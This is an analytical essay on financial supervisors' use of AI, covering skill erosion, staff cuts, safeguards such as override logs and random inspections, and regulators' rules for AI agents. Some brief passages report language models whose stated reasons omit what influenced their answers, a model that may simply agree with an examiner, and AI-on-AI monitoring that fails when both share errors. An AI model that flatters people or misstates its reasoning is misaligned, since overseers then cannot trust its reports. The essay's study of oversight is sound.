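*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a study of an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Some of the firm's accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value over time. The country's tax and accounting rules treat this loss differently, so someone has to keep a record of the difference from year to year.

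In 2008 the firm introduced software that did the calculations and produced finished tax reports. It worked so well that the accountants stopped checking the reports, although they remained legally responsible for them. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. The firm put one employee in charge of following changes in the rules and teaching the others, one of whom later admitted that she often tuned out.

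Seven years later, the firm dropped the software because it wanted a single system for everything. The managers didn't realise how much work the old software had been doing, and the replacement had no functions for fixed assets. The employee in charge of the rules left soon afterwards. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began to ask about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the tax and accounting figures. One accountant said they hadn't known that the software did this, or that it needed doing.

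The firm had to call in the software company's consultants to repair the accounts. Its own staff studied the manual, worked backwards from old records and attended compulsory training, and by mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving.

All four losses occurred at this one firm. An accountant with 15 years there felt unsure how to do a task she had once known well. Two others had joined the department around the time the software arrived and never learned the finer points. The employee who knew the most left, and the managers chose replacement software without knowing what it had to do.

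Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe a vicious circle. Relying on the software made the work easier, so the accountants paid less attention to it. Their skills declined, which made the work harder to do by hand and so increased their reliance. Because results were good, the firm had no reason to insist on training. The software's reliability contributed to the decline, because frequent mistakes would have kept the accountants alert. An authority may therefore have more reason to worry about skills when a tool is good than when it is mediocre.

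The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of them from the firm, and some documents. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before or after. Some of their trouble may have come from having more manual work and a worse system rather than from lost skills. The researchers came across the problem while studying something else, so the case can show how skills erode but not how often they do.

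Auditors are closer to bank examiners because both check other people's figures. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite several studies of auditors, including one by Dowling and co-authors from 2008, as evidence that relying heavily on decision aids can erode even highly experienced auditors' skills. The danger is easy to see with restrictive systems, which prescribe the steps of an audit and leave the auditor little to work out. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues criticise these studies for linking skill to single factors, such as task complexity, and so missing how the loss builds up over time. Weaker knowledge among auditors who use restrictive software may also have another cause. For example, their firms may train staff less.

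### Do doctors get worse without their AI?

Researchers have tested how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI, before and after they had used it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths, including adenomas, which can develop into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, which Budzyń and colleagues carried out at four centres in Poland. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

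A drop of this size matters to patients because missed adenomas can become cancers. But the study compared two periods without random assignment. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the periods, and detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

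| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI. Afterwards they did about as well as at the start, once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each procedure. The experienced doctors showed no significant change in either phase. Of the six experienced doctors, three found growths more often at the end than at the start and three less often.

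The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI enough to lose skill, since it didn't help them find more growths.

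In the last phase of the Norwegian trial, three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change among them. The result for the experienced doctors is more certain. Their odds of finding a growth after the AI phase were 0.93 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure, 0.69, is below that range. The Norwegian data are therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, though the two studies measured different things and a smaller loss remains possible.

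A supervisor who uses a tool at some banks and works without it at others is in a similar position to the Polish doctors. If the tool can't read one bank's scanned documents, she has to read them herself, and may do it less carefully than she used to. But spotting a growth on a screen is a fast visual task that doctors repeat hundreds of times. Assessing a bank takes weeks, and the studies don't show how quickly people lose that skill.

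### Learning a skill with AI at hand

Juniors who start out with AI have no earlier skill to lose, so the question is how much they learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half of them, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

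Programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than those who didn't, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin call the difference 17 per cent, and Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the AI. The gap was widest on test questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them, which is probably how they learned. This is worrying for anyone who expects juniors to review a tool's work, because reviewers have to find errors.

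How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns of use. Four people had the AI write all the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39 per cent on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, and they took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. Seven people asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI.

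These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious and might have learned more anyway. The whole experiment covered only about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks. More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience and were only learning a new library, whereas a junior supervisor has to learn over several years what a weak bank looks like.

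Other trials have found that using AI can either raise or lower people's later performance without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports a trial in which some of the 211 participants were given an AI assistant, which raised their later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. It was concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, found that AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The decline was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

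Junior staff can still learn when they use AI. A recruit who asks a tool why a property valuation matters and then reads the loan file may learn faster than she would alone, but she may learn very little if she asks the tool to assess the file and then corrects the wording. The second approach is probably quicker, so an authority that measures a tool's success by the time it saves will encourage it.

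### Could the authority still replace its tool?

An authority's staff may each be competent and still be unable, as a group, to judge the tool they depend on. Suppose two vendors offer software that rates how well a bank's board challenges its chief executive. The authority runs both tools on 100 sets of board minutes, and the ratings differ for 20 of them. Somebody has to read those 20 sets and decide which rating is right. Staff who have spent years editing one tool's output may prefer its ratings simply because they look familiar.

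Models that learn from examiners' ratings need new ratings to stay up to date. If examiners see a model's score before they rate a bank, they will partly copy it, and the next model will learn from those ratings. The authority would then lack an independent standard for judging either the model or its examiners, even if it had kept every rating.

Some authorities may never have had the expertise. Many of those that Boeddu and colleagues surveyed, especially in Africa, describe skill gaps and difficulty attracting and keeping talent as fundamental challenges. Several authorities are trying to combine supervisory and technical knowledge in the same teams. This makes sense because an engineer can test whether a tool runs reliably but may not notice that it has ignored the most worrying sentence in a bank's risk report, while an examiner who notices the omission may not know how to fix the tool.

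The accounting firm could call the company that had built its software, but a supervisor in the same position might have to show confidential bank documents to an outsider or wait until the vendor had time. It would also have little bargaining power over the price.

### When supervisors leave

Authorities lost expertise long before AI, and economists have used two such episodes in the United States to study the effects of supervision. Kandrac and Schlusche studied a savings-bank supervisor's office that moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas, in 1983. Most of the supervisory staff did not move with it, and the office carried out fewer examinations for a time. Savings banks in its district then took more risk than similar ones elsewhere. Gopalan and co-authors studied banks after a federal regulator closed the field offices that had supervised them. These banks relied more on borrowed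 money and less on capital, and became more likely to fail.

Both studies suggest that banks respond when supervision weakens. They are weaker evidence about the effect of lost expertise, because other aspects of supervision changed at the same time. In the savings-bank case, the authority lost experienced people, but it also had fewer people to carry out examinations. Closing a field office puts examiners farther from banks, which makes visits harder and informal contact rarer, even if the same examiners work from another city and keep their knowledge. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would have to compare offices that carry out the same number of equally thorough examinations but whose staff differ in experience.

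The Brazilian study of suptech alerts provides slightly more direct evidence on this, since banks responded more strongly when a more experienced supervisor followed up. But experienced supervisors may also have handled the more serious cases, which could explain the stronger response.

How much an authority loses when an examiner leaves depends on what she knew. Hirtle and Lopez found that examination ratings go stale quickly, which suggests that much of what she knew about a bank's current condition would have been out of date within three years. Her knowledge of how to question a banker, or of how the managers behaved in the last crisis, probably stays useful for longer, and her successor may need years to acquire it.

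An authority that uses AI can carry out more checks even as it loses expertise. In the savings-bank case, both the number of examinations and the expertise behind them fell, and the drop in examinations was easy to measure. With AI, an authority could lose half of its experienced examiners and still complete as many assessments as before. The two US episodes can't show how banks would respond if only expertise fell. Banks might take more risk if they noticed that the new staff asked easier questions, or they might behave as before because the authority still seemed to be watching.

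### US staff cuts and AI

In 2025 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and supervises many US banks, announced plans to cut staff. The plans came during a wider drive to shrink the federal government, so AI may not have been the reason, but they still affect how well the authorities can adopt new tools.

AI could also change supervision a good deal. In *The New AI Jobs in Supervision*, mhsu2112 cites an estimate by the Stanford researchers Kazinnik and Brynjolfsson that AI could augment roughly half of the work at the Federal Reserve, with supervision making up the largest share of the workers. The estimate doesn't show how much of this work staff already do with AI.

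Staff cuts can speed up the loss of people who learned the job without AI. In the earlier example, an authority that lost 10 per cent of its original staff each year had 48 of 100 left after seven years. If it instead cuts 30 posts in the first year and then loses 10 per cent of the remaining original staff annually, about 37 are left. The actual figure could be lower, because early departure offers often appeal most to people close to retirement, who tend to have the most experience.

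The people who stay have more banks to cover and less time to teach. They are likely to delegate more to their tools, and the programmers' experiment suggests that people learn little when they delegate everything. The tools may also hide the effects of the cuts for a while, because reports still arrive on time and every bank still gets a score. At the accounting firm, nobody saw a problem as long as the software was running.

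An authority that has already lost staff may be better off with AI than without it. If it has 70 examiners for work that used to occupy 100, some assessments may not get done unless a tool drafts them. This is a good argument for using the tool, but it doesn't show that the tool has replaced what the missing 30 examiners knew. If examinations later become less thorough, researchers may find it hard to tell whether the cause was the staff cuts, the tools or both.

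### What tools can preserve

Tools can also help an authority keep knowledge. Staff take their memories with them when they leave, and their successors may never find the inspection reports, letters and decisions they left behind. One authority in Prenio's survey helps to settle disputes between financial firms and their customers, and is training a chatbot on past decisions so that staff can search for similar cases and treat them consistently. Another has built a prototype that helps inspectors with firms' documents and could also find similar issues from past inspections. A third is developing a chatbot for its rules, because new supervisors in particular spend a lot of time looking for them. The chatbot cites its sources and suggests follow-up questions, so a recruit may find a rule that she didn't know to ask about.

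These examples show what authorities hope for, since the tools were still prototypes or in development. But the idea is plausible, and even the accounting firm's experience offers some support for it. When its staff had to relearn their work, the old software's records and manual were among their best sources.

Such a system can store only what somebody has written down. Mhsu2112, who is enthusiastic about AI in supervision, points out that much of what makes an organisation work "lives in people's heads". Experienced staff know which data to treat with caution, and can tell whether a process has gone wrong or has sensibly adapted to new information. Mhsu2112 proposes that these people become "integrators" who help build their knowledge into the authority's AI systems, and adds that the best candidates are likely to be the most sceptical at first, because they have seen many new systems achieve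 very little.

Explaining their work to a developer could help examiners put some of their unwritten knowledge into writing, which might be useful even if the tool later fails. But people often can't say how they reach a judgement. An examiner may sense that a finance director is hiding something without being able to name the signs, and her junior colleague would learn more by sitting next to her in the meeting than by reading her explanation.

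Stored cases also preserve old mistakes, such as US examiners' leniency towards fast-growing banks before the 2008 crisis. If a recruit in 2007 had asked a chatbot with access to those examiners' files how to rate such a bank, it might well have pointed her to many favourable precedents. The same process spreads both good and bad practice, and an authority can't always tell which it is spreading until a bank fails.

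The most common argument for AI is that it frees people for harder work. Mhsu2112 expects AI agents to shorten examinations and allow lighter continuous monitoring. If the authority has examiners spend the saved time questioning bank managers, they may become better at the part of the job that software does worst. An employee of the accounting firm said people could use the hours saved by automation to understand their subject better, but the accountants who handled fixed assets moved on to other tasks and understood the subject less.

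Some skills are also not worth keeping, such as searching a paper archive quickly when the digital one works. Losing a skill is harmful when the authority needs that skill to check the tool, to act without the tool or to decide what to do about a bank. Translation is a borderline case. An inspector who uses the ECB's Athena to translate a bank's documents can still judge the loans, but a team that can't read the original language won't notice when a warning is mistranslated as a routine remark.

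Any loss of skill from using language models has probably only just begun, since staff at nearly all the authorities in Prenio's survey could still do their work without them. Most authorities can still assess how well their staff work unaided before they come to depend on AI. The accounting firm had no record of how well its staff worked unaided, and it learned what they had forgotten only when the tax agency wrote with a question.

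## How can supervisors use AI without handing over their judgement?

An authority can protect its staff's judgement most easily before it buys an AI tool, while it can still decide what the tool may do and what the vendor must provide. Other safeguards take effect only once staff use the tool, and some take years to produce results.

Suppose an authority that oversees 1,000 banks wants help choosing which ones to inspect. It plans to buy a tool in which an early-warning model scores each bank from its returns, and a language model reads the bank's risk reports and writes a page of reasons for each high score. Like the tool in the earlier example, this one would flag 65 banks a year, 16 of them in trouble, and miss four other troubled banks. One of the flagged banks is a mid-sized lender to property developers, and the authority will eventually have to decide whether it needs more capital.

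### Limits on what the tool may do

The authority must first decide what staff may use the score for. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its examiners assess how banks use AI. According to National Law Review, examiners may consider how serious a decision's consequences are and whether the bank could reverse it. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

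For a supervisor's tool, limits based on consequence and reversibility might look like this:

| Use of the score | If the tool wrongly flags | If the tool wrongly passes | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing loan files | An inspector loses an hour | A bad loan stays out of the sample | The tool may choose, but inspectors also open some files at random |
| Choosing banks to inspect | A sound bank loses a few weeks | Losses may grow for years | The tool may add banks to the examiners' list but not remove any |
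| Raising a capital requirement | The bank may lend less until the authority corrects the mistake | The bank's capital stays too thin | Staff need evidence that stands without the score |
| Imposing a fine | The bank suffers damage that an appeal may not fully repair | A breach goes unpunished | The score may start an investigation but not prove a breach |

The OCC is mainly concerned with what happens when a bank's system does something wrong. A supervisor also has to consider what happens when a tool misses a problem. A needless inspection ends after a few weeks, but when the tool passes a failing bank, nobody knows there is a mistake to correct. An authority that considered only the harm from false alarms would class choosing which banks to inspect as a low-risk use, and might give the tool too much autonomy.

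These limits make the authority somewhat less efficient, since staff have to inspect banks on two lists instead of one. Nobody appears to have tested whether supervisors stick to such limits, which could easily weaken over time. Once the score is on everyone's dashboard, staff may begin to cite it in capital proposals without approval for that use. The authority could require a new assessment for every new use, similar to the ECB's practice. Machado says each AI use case there must undergo an internal operational risk assessment before staff may even build a prototype.

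### What the contract should secure

The contract determines whether the authority can still check and replace the tool in five years. It should require the vendor to document the training data and known weaknesses, give notice of any change to the model, retrain the model when banks change, and let the authority leave with its data and records.

Notice of changes is particularly important for language models, because the vendor may not control the model that its product uses. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 65 per cent of the 130 authorities it surveyed use internal workflows built on external foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots). OpenAI was the most common provider, with 48 per cent. If OpenAI or another supplier updates its model in March and the tool flags fewer banks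 in April, the authority can't easily tell whether the banks or the software changed. To find out, it could keep, say, 200 old bank files with known outcomes and run the tool on them after every update.

Strong contract terms may raise the price and discourage small vendors from bidding. Somebody also has to maintain the test files and keep them out of the vendor's training data. A good contract alone would probably not have saved the accounting firm that dropped its fixed-asset software, because its managers wouldn't have known what to ask for. The authority also needs to keep a few people who can write the specification for a replacement.

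### Checking the data before the score

The property lender's score is only as accurate as the returns the bank submits. If the bank reports developer loans as loans to investment funds, the early-warning model receives a wrong figure, and the language model may summarise a risk report that repeats it. The authority can compare the returns with a national credit register, if it has one, or ask for the raw records of a few hundred loans and recalculate the totals.

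This safeguard has some of the best evidence behind it, although none of that evidence comes from a test of an AI tool. Correia and colleagues found that banks revised their accounts after US examinations, and Brazilian banks raised their provisions after suptech alerts. Both findings suggest that outside checks uncover losses that don't appear in reported data.

Independent checks require data that many authorities lack. Resch reports in *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* that 64 per cent of authorities cite fragmented or inconsistent data as a key challenge. Some indicators that look independent are also not. For example, a bank's share price may seem to confirm its accounts when investors have relied on those same accounts.

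### A written view before the score

Before the examiner responsible for the property lender can open the tool's score, she reads the bank's returns and risk report, writes half a page on what worries her and gives a provisional risk grade. This should make it harder for her to accept the score without thinking. It also leaves a record of what she concluded before seeing it, which the authority may need when it has to give the bank its real reasons.

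If the authority asks for a written view only on flagged banks, however, the examiner already knows the most important part of the output, which is that the bank was flagged. The authority could mix 15 randomly chosen unflagged banks with the 65 flagged ones and not tell examiners which are which. At two hours each, the 80 written views would take 160 hours, or about a month of one person's work.

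It is less clear how much decisions improve when an examiner writes down her view before seeing the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it for a first or a second opinion, so the order may matter less than one would hope. Dutch police officers trusted a tool more when it agreed with their intuition, and an examiner who has written hers down may be even more reluctant to change her mind. A colleague who hasn't written a view could compare the examiner's assessment with the AI's. The examiner should also keep her view out of the language model's instructions, because Young's tests suggest that the model may simply agree with her.

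### Evidence the examiner can open

When the examiner opens the output, each reason should link to the passage or figure that supports it. If the tool reports that the property lender's valuations are out of date, she should be able to open the page of the risk report that gives their dates. Machado says the evidence at the ECB should always be "just one click away".

Links to sources protect well against invented facts, but checking a dozen of them at five minutes each takes an hour per bank. A busy examiner may skip the check because most links will turn out to be correct. Doctors were better at judging a model when they could verify its use of tools, but this is weak evidence that links help.

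The output should also list the documents that the tool read and those it could not process, such as scanned letters, because a link cannot lead to a passage the tool ignored. If the bank's correspondence with its valuers is on the second list, the examiner knows to read it first.

Machado also promises that a tool's reasoning "must always be at our fingertips", whether the tool proposes a paragraph for a letter or flags a risk. This is a much harder standard for a language model to meet. The ECB can display the reasons a model writes, but the experiments on hints suggest these reasons often leave out what influenced the answer. Supervisors can therefore rely more safely on the sources than on the written reasoning.

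### Keeping a record of overrides

Staff will disagree with some flags, and the authority needs to find out whether the staff are right. In the earlier example, a reviewer cleared 32 of the 65 flagged banks. Thirty were false alarms and two were in trouble. If nobody inspects the 32, the log will contain 32 overrides and no mistakes, at least until one of the two troubled banks nears failure.

The authority could inspect eight of the 32 anyway, chosen at random. Its chance of including at least one of the two troubled banks is:

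1 − (24/32 × 23/31) ≈ 0.44

If the same pattern repeats every year, the chance over four years rises to about 90 per cent. The authority loses a quarter of the inspections that the reviewer saved, but it can estimate how often staff correct the tool and how often they are wrong to do so. These two rates determine whether human review helps.

The log should record why staff accept the tool's output as well as why they overrule it. If they have to explain only their disagreements, agreeing becomes the easier choice, and a manager who later looks for someone to blame will find only the people who disagreed. Requiring a short reason for every decision avoids this, though staff may soon start pasting in the same sentence. Some evidence suggests that having to answer for a decision reduces automation bias, but a record is unlikely to have that effect if nobody reads it.

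### Some inspections at random

Of the safeguards here, only random inspections give every unflagged bank some chance of a close look. The strongest evidence for them comes from the US tax study, which could show what ordinary audits missed only because the tax agency had also audited some taxpayers at random.

But a bank supervisor has far fewer cases, so the safeguard would noticeably reduce the number of troubled banks it finds. If the authority moves five of its 65 inspections from flagged banks to random unflagged ones, it can expect to miss 5 × 16/65, or about 1.2, troubled banks a year that it would otherwise have found. It can expect to find only 5 × 4/935, or about 0.02, troubled banks a year among the unflagged ones, which is about one every 47 years.

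A sensible authority would therefore use many light checks rather than rely on a handful of full inspections. If a light check, such as reading 20 loan files remotely, costs a tenth as much as a full inspection, the same budget pays for 50 a year, giving about a one-in-five chance of reaching a missed bank. The light check might still overlook the problem. The authority could also favour unflagged banks if an examiner raised concerns about them in her written view, as long as every other bank keeps some chance of selection. This would use what people know without letting the staff or the tool exclude a bank completely.

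### From inspection to decision

Inspectors visit the property lender and find that a third of its valuations are more than three years old. Staff propose a higher capital requirement. They should base the proposal on the valuations and disclose what part the score played.

The inspection itself is also a safeguard, provided inspectors don't treat the tool's page of reasons as a list of things to confirm. They could examine part of the loan book before reading that page. This adds little work, though they may spend some of their time on loans that the page would have led them to skip.

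### Working without the tool

Staff could do the whole assessment without the AI tool once a year, or for one bank in ten. The authority would lose about a tenth of the time the tool saves. In return, it would regularly test what its staff can still do, have a fallback if the tool fails, and get some ratings the tool had not influenced, which it could use to retrain the model.

It is uncertain whether this preserves skills. The two colonoscopy studies do not establish how much skill doctors lose, but the Polish doctors' detection rate fell even though they still did some procedures without AI, so occasional unaided work may not be enough. Unaided work is probably most useful for juniors, who have never done a full assessment, if a senior colleague goes through the result with them. Without that review, a recruit who does one file a year may not learn much.

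### What authorities do now

The ECB appears to have several of these safeguards. Besides the risk assessments and source links, Machado describes targeted training, communities in which developers share good practice, and sandboxes where teams can experiment and reproduce results. For material outputs that affect banks, he wants human understanding and judgement to be central, not merely "in the loop". He doesn't mention random inspections, regular work without the tools, or having supervisors write down their views before they see the AI's output. According to Resch, the UK's FCA requires an independent evaluation of every use case before deployment. This can catch a bad tool, but it can't show how staff will behave after several years of using a good one.

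Many other authorities have less in place. Resch, writing in an opinion article, takes these figures from the *State of SupTech Report 2025*:

| Safeguard | Share of authorities |
|---|---|
| No formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision | 37% |
| Dedicated internal framework for suptech | 3% |
| Regular ethical audits | 6% |
| Published reports on how AI affects supervisory decisions | 5% |
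| Mandatory training in ethical AI principles for developers and users | 12% |

The figure of 37 per cent is less alarming than it looks. Resch also reports that 67 per cent of agencies are deploying, piloting or exploring AI, which leaves about a third that are not. If both percentages cover the same authorities, many of those without a framework may have no AI to govern. The smaller figures are more worrying. Fewer than one in 20 of the authorities that use or explore AI have a dedicated framework, even assuming that every authority with such a framework is among them.

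Resch points out that authorities are unlikely to find bias if they don't look for it, which may be why only 8.1 per cent of authorities call algorithmic bias or discrimination a barrier to deployment. They may overlook lost skills for the same reason. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 42 per cent of authorities named the loss of human oversight and "collective forgetting" as a top risk of AI in finance, compared with 60 per cent of traditional financial institutions. Sixty-three per cent of authorities also found it difficult to measure the value of their AI, and an authority that can't tell what a tool contributes will find it hard to tell how much expertise it has lost by using it.

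Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, in *Making Suptech Work*, used survey data from 112 authorities in 97 countries. They found that authorities with institution-wide strategies for digital transformation, data governance and suptech used about 20 more applications on average than other authorities, and had fewer difficulties with design and implementation. The strategies may not be the cause, because larger and richer authorities may have both more strategies and more tools. Still, the findings don't support the worry some managers have that governance rules slow useful projects down.

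### What supervisors ask of banks

Judging by what they publish, supervisors have thought harder about banks' AI than about their own. In April 2026 the US banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk, the danger that a firm makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or because staff misuse it. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) sets out a risk-based approach and rescinds earlier guidance, including the main document from 2011. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

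The OCC's November framework deals mainly with the systems that the April guidance leaves out. It refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, the name the US government now uses for all AI. If a bank owned a tool like the one in the example, the April guidance would cover the early-warning model, and examiners would use the November framework for the language model.

The framework has four illustrative risk tiers. Real-time credit decisions are in the most critical tier and AI-assisted underwriting is in the next, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Examiners can also consider whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies its legal duties, such as telling customers why it refused them credit. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that testing a system once may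 not be enough when its outputs vary or a vendor can change it.

The OCC goes further on human review than most of the rules that Green criticised. It says a reviewer may need the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or halt an action. Too many approvals, or too little time to intervene, can make the review ineffective. Many authorities would struggle to meet this standard themselves. An examiner who has 20 minutes for each flagged bank, or who sees only the tool's summary, lacks the necessary capacity or information.

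The OCC's framework does not bind banks, let alone the authorities. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes it as a resource for examiners, not a source of enforceable standards. But an authority's internal auditors could put the same questions to their own colleagues. This would suit the OCC itself, which notes that it prepared the framework "with the assistance of SI".

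An authority can fairly argue that its tools need lighter controls than a bank's against mistaken actions, because they don't move money or refuse anyone credit, and a person can stop most of these mistakes. The argument is weaker for omissions. A bank also has a supervisor to check whether its controls work, while an authority usually answers only to auditors, courts and parliament, who see its tools much less often.

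### Do supervisors need AI agents?

In the example so far, a person receives the tool's output and decides what happens next. An agent could instead request missing documents from the property lender, compare them with the lender's returns, change its risk score and schedule an inspection, with little human review between the steps.

The FCA has moved furthest towards this idea. In July 2026, its *Mills Review* called an "Agentic Supervisory Model" a "necessity". The review argues that as firms and consumers delegate more to AI, risks will shift from harm within a single firm to harm across the whole system, which the FCA needs AI to detect. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the model would add system-wide monitoring to the supervision of individual firms. The FCA has not yet adopted the model, which is one of seven recommendations for its board to consider.

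The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance makes a similar argument about pace. In its survey, 52 per cent of financial firms were piloting or using agentic AI. The Standard's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* reports that the centre wants supervisors to adopt agents too, to match the systems they oversee.

The case for letting AI act without waiting for a person depends on how quickly a problem develops. Market manipulation by trading software, a cyberattack or a run on deposits may do its damage before a person has read the first alert. Bad property loans take years to bring down a bank, so it makes little difference if an examiner reads about them a day late. Even for fast problems, an authority may need AI only for monitoring. An agent that monitored deposits overnight and woke a supervisor when a run began would give warning in time and leave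 the decision to a person.

The opposing argument is that people cannot supervise the agents properly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance for financial firms in June 2026. An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. The FSB accepted that people can't check each step in real time, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. For agents, it pointed to "human-in-command" oversight, in which people limit what an agent may do but don't approve its individual decisions.

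Checking every step an AI agent takes quickly becomes unmanageable for a supervisor too. The FCA's planned agent will oversee around 9,000 small firms. If it took 50 steps per firm each month and a person needed one minute to check each step, the checks would take 7,500 hours a month, which is full-time work for about 50 people, so the agent would hardly reduce the number of staff needed.

The FSB's final guidance of 15 October strengthened human oversight of AI agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent has to ask for human approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This change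 seems wise, because a manager who has watched a junior colleague handle 50 easy cases well has some idea of how she will handle a harder one, but the same record may be a much weaker guide to what an agent will do.

The guidance is for financial firms, and the triggers would work less well for a supervisor. A bank can make its agent ask before it sends a large payment, because the dangerous event is an action. A supervisor's agent may do most harm when it takes no action. If the FCA's agent needed approval only to contact a firm, and it proposed contacting 90 of the 9,000 in a month, staff could review those 90 cases carefully but would learn nothing about the other 8,910. The FCA would also have to review a random sample of the firms the agent left alone, and should subtract the cost of that review from the savings.

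Supervisors can also extend oversight by having one AI system check another. In its draft, the FSB expected this to become more common, and some securities regulators are already experimenting with what the International Organization of Securities Commissions calls "AI as a judge". As with authorities that share a tool, the benefit depends on how different the two systems' errors are. If both run on the same language model and make the same mistakes, the second won't catch the first's errors, and staff may feel safer than they should.

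One bank in the FSB's draft uses a more promising arrangement. Its fraud system monitors more than 80 million signals a day, and an agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud. Analysts approve each rule before it goes live but don't have to look at each signal. The system has helped create or update three quarters of the bank's rules for card fraud, and helped cut fraud losses by over 20 per cent in half a year. The figures have no control group, and a bank learns about most card fraud quickly because customers complain.

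An authority could use agents in the same way. Staff would test a rule such as "follow up every small firm whose transaction reports stop for two weeks" on past cases before approving it. This would suit the routine checks on the FCA's 9,000 firms. It would be much less useful for the property lender, because no rule can determine in advance whether its managers deserve more time to correct their valuations.
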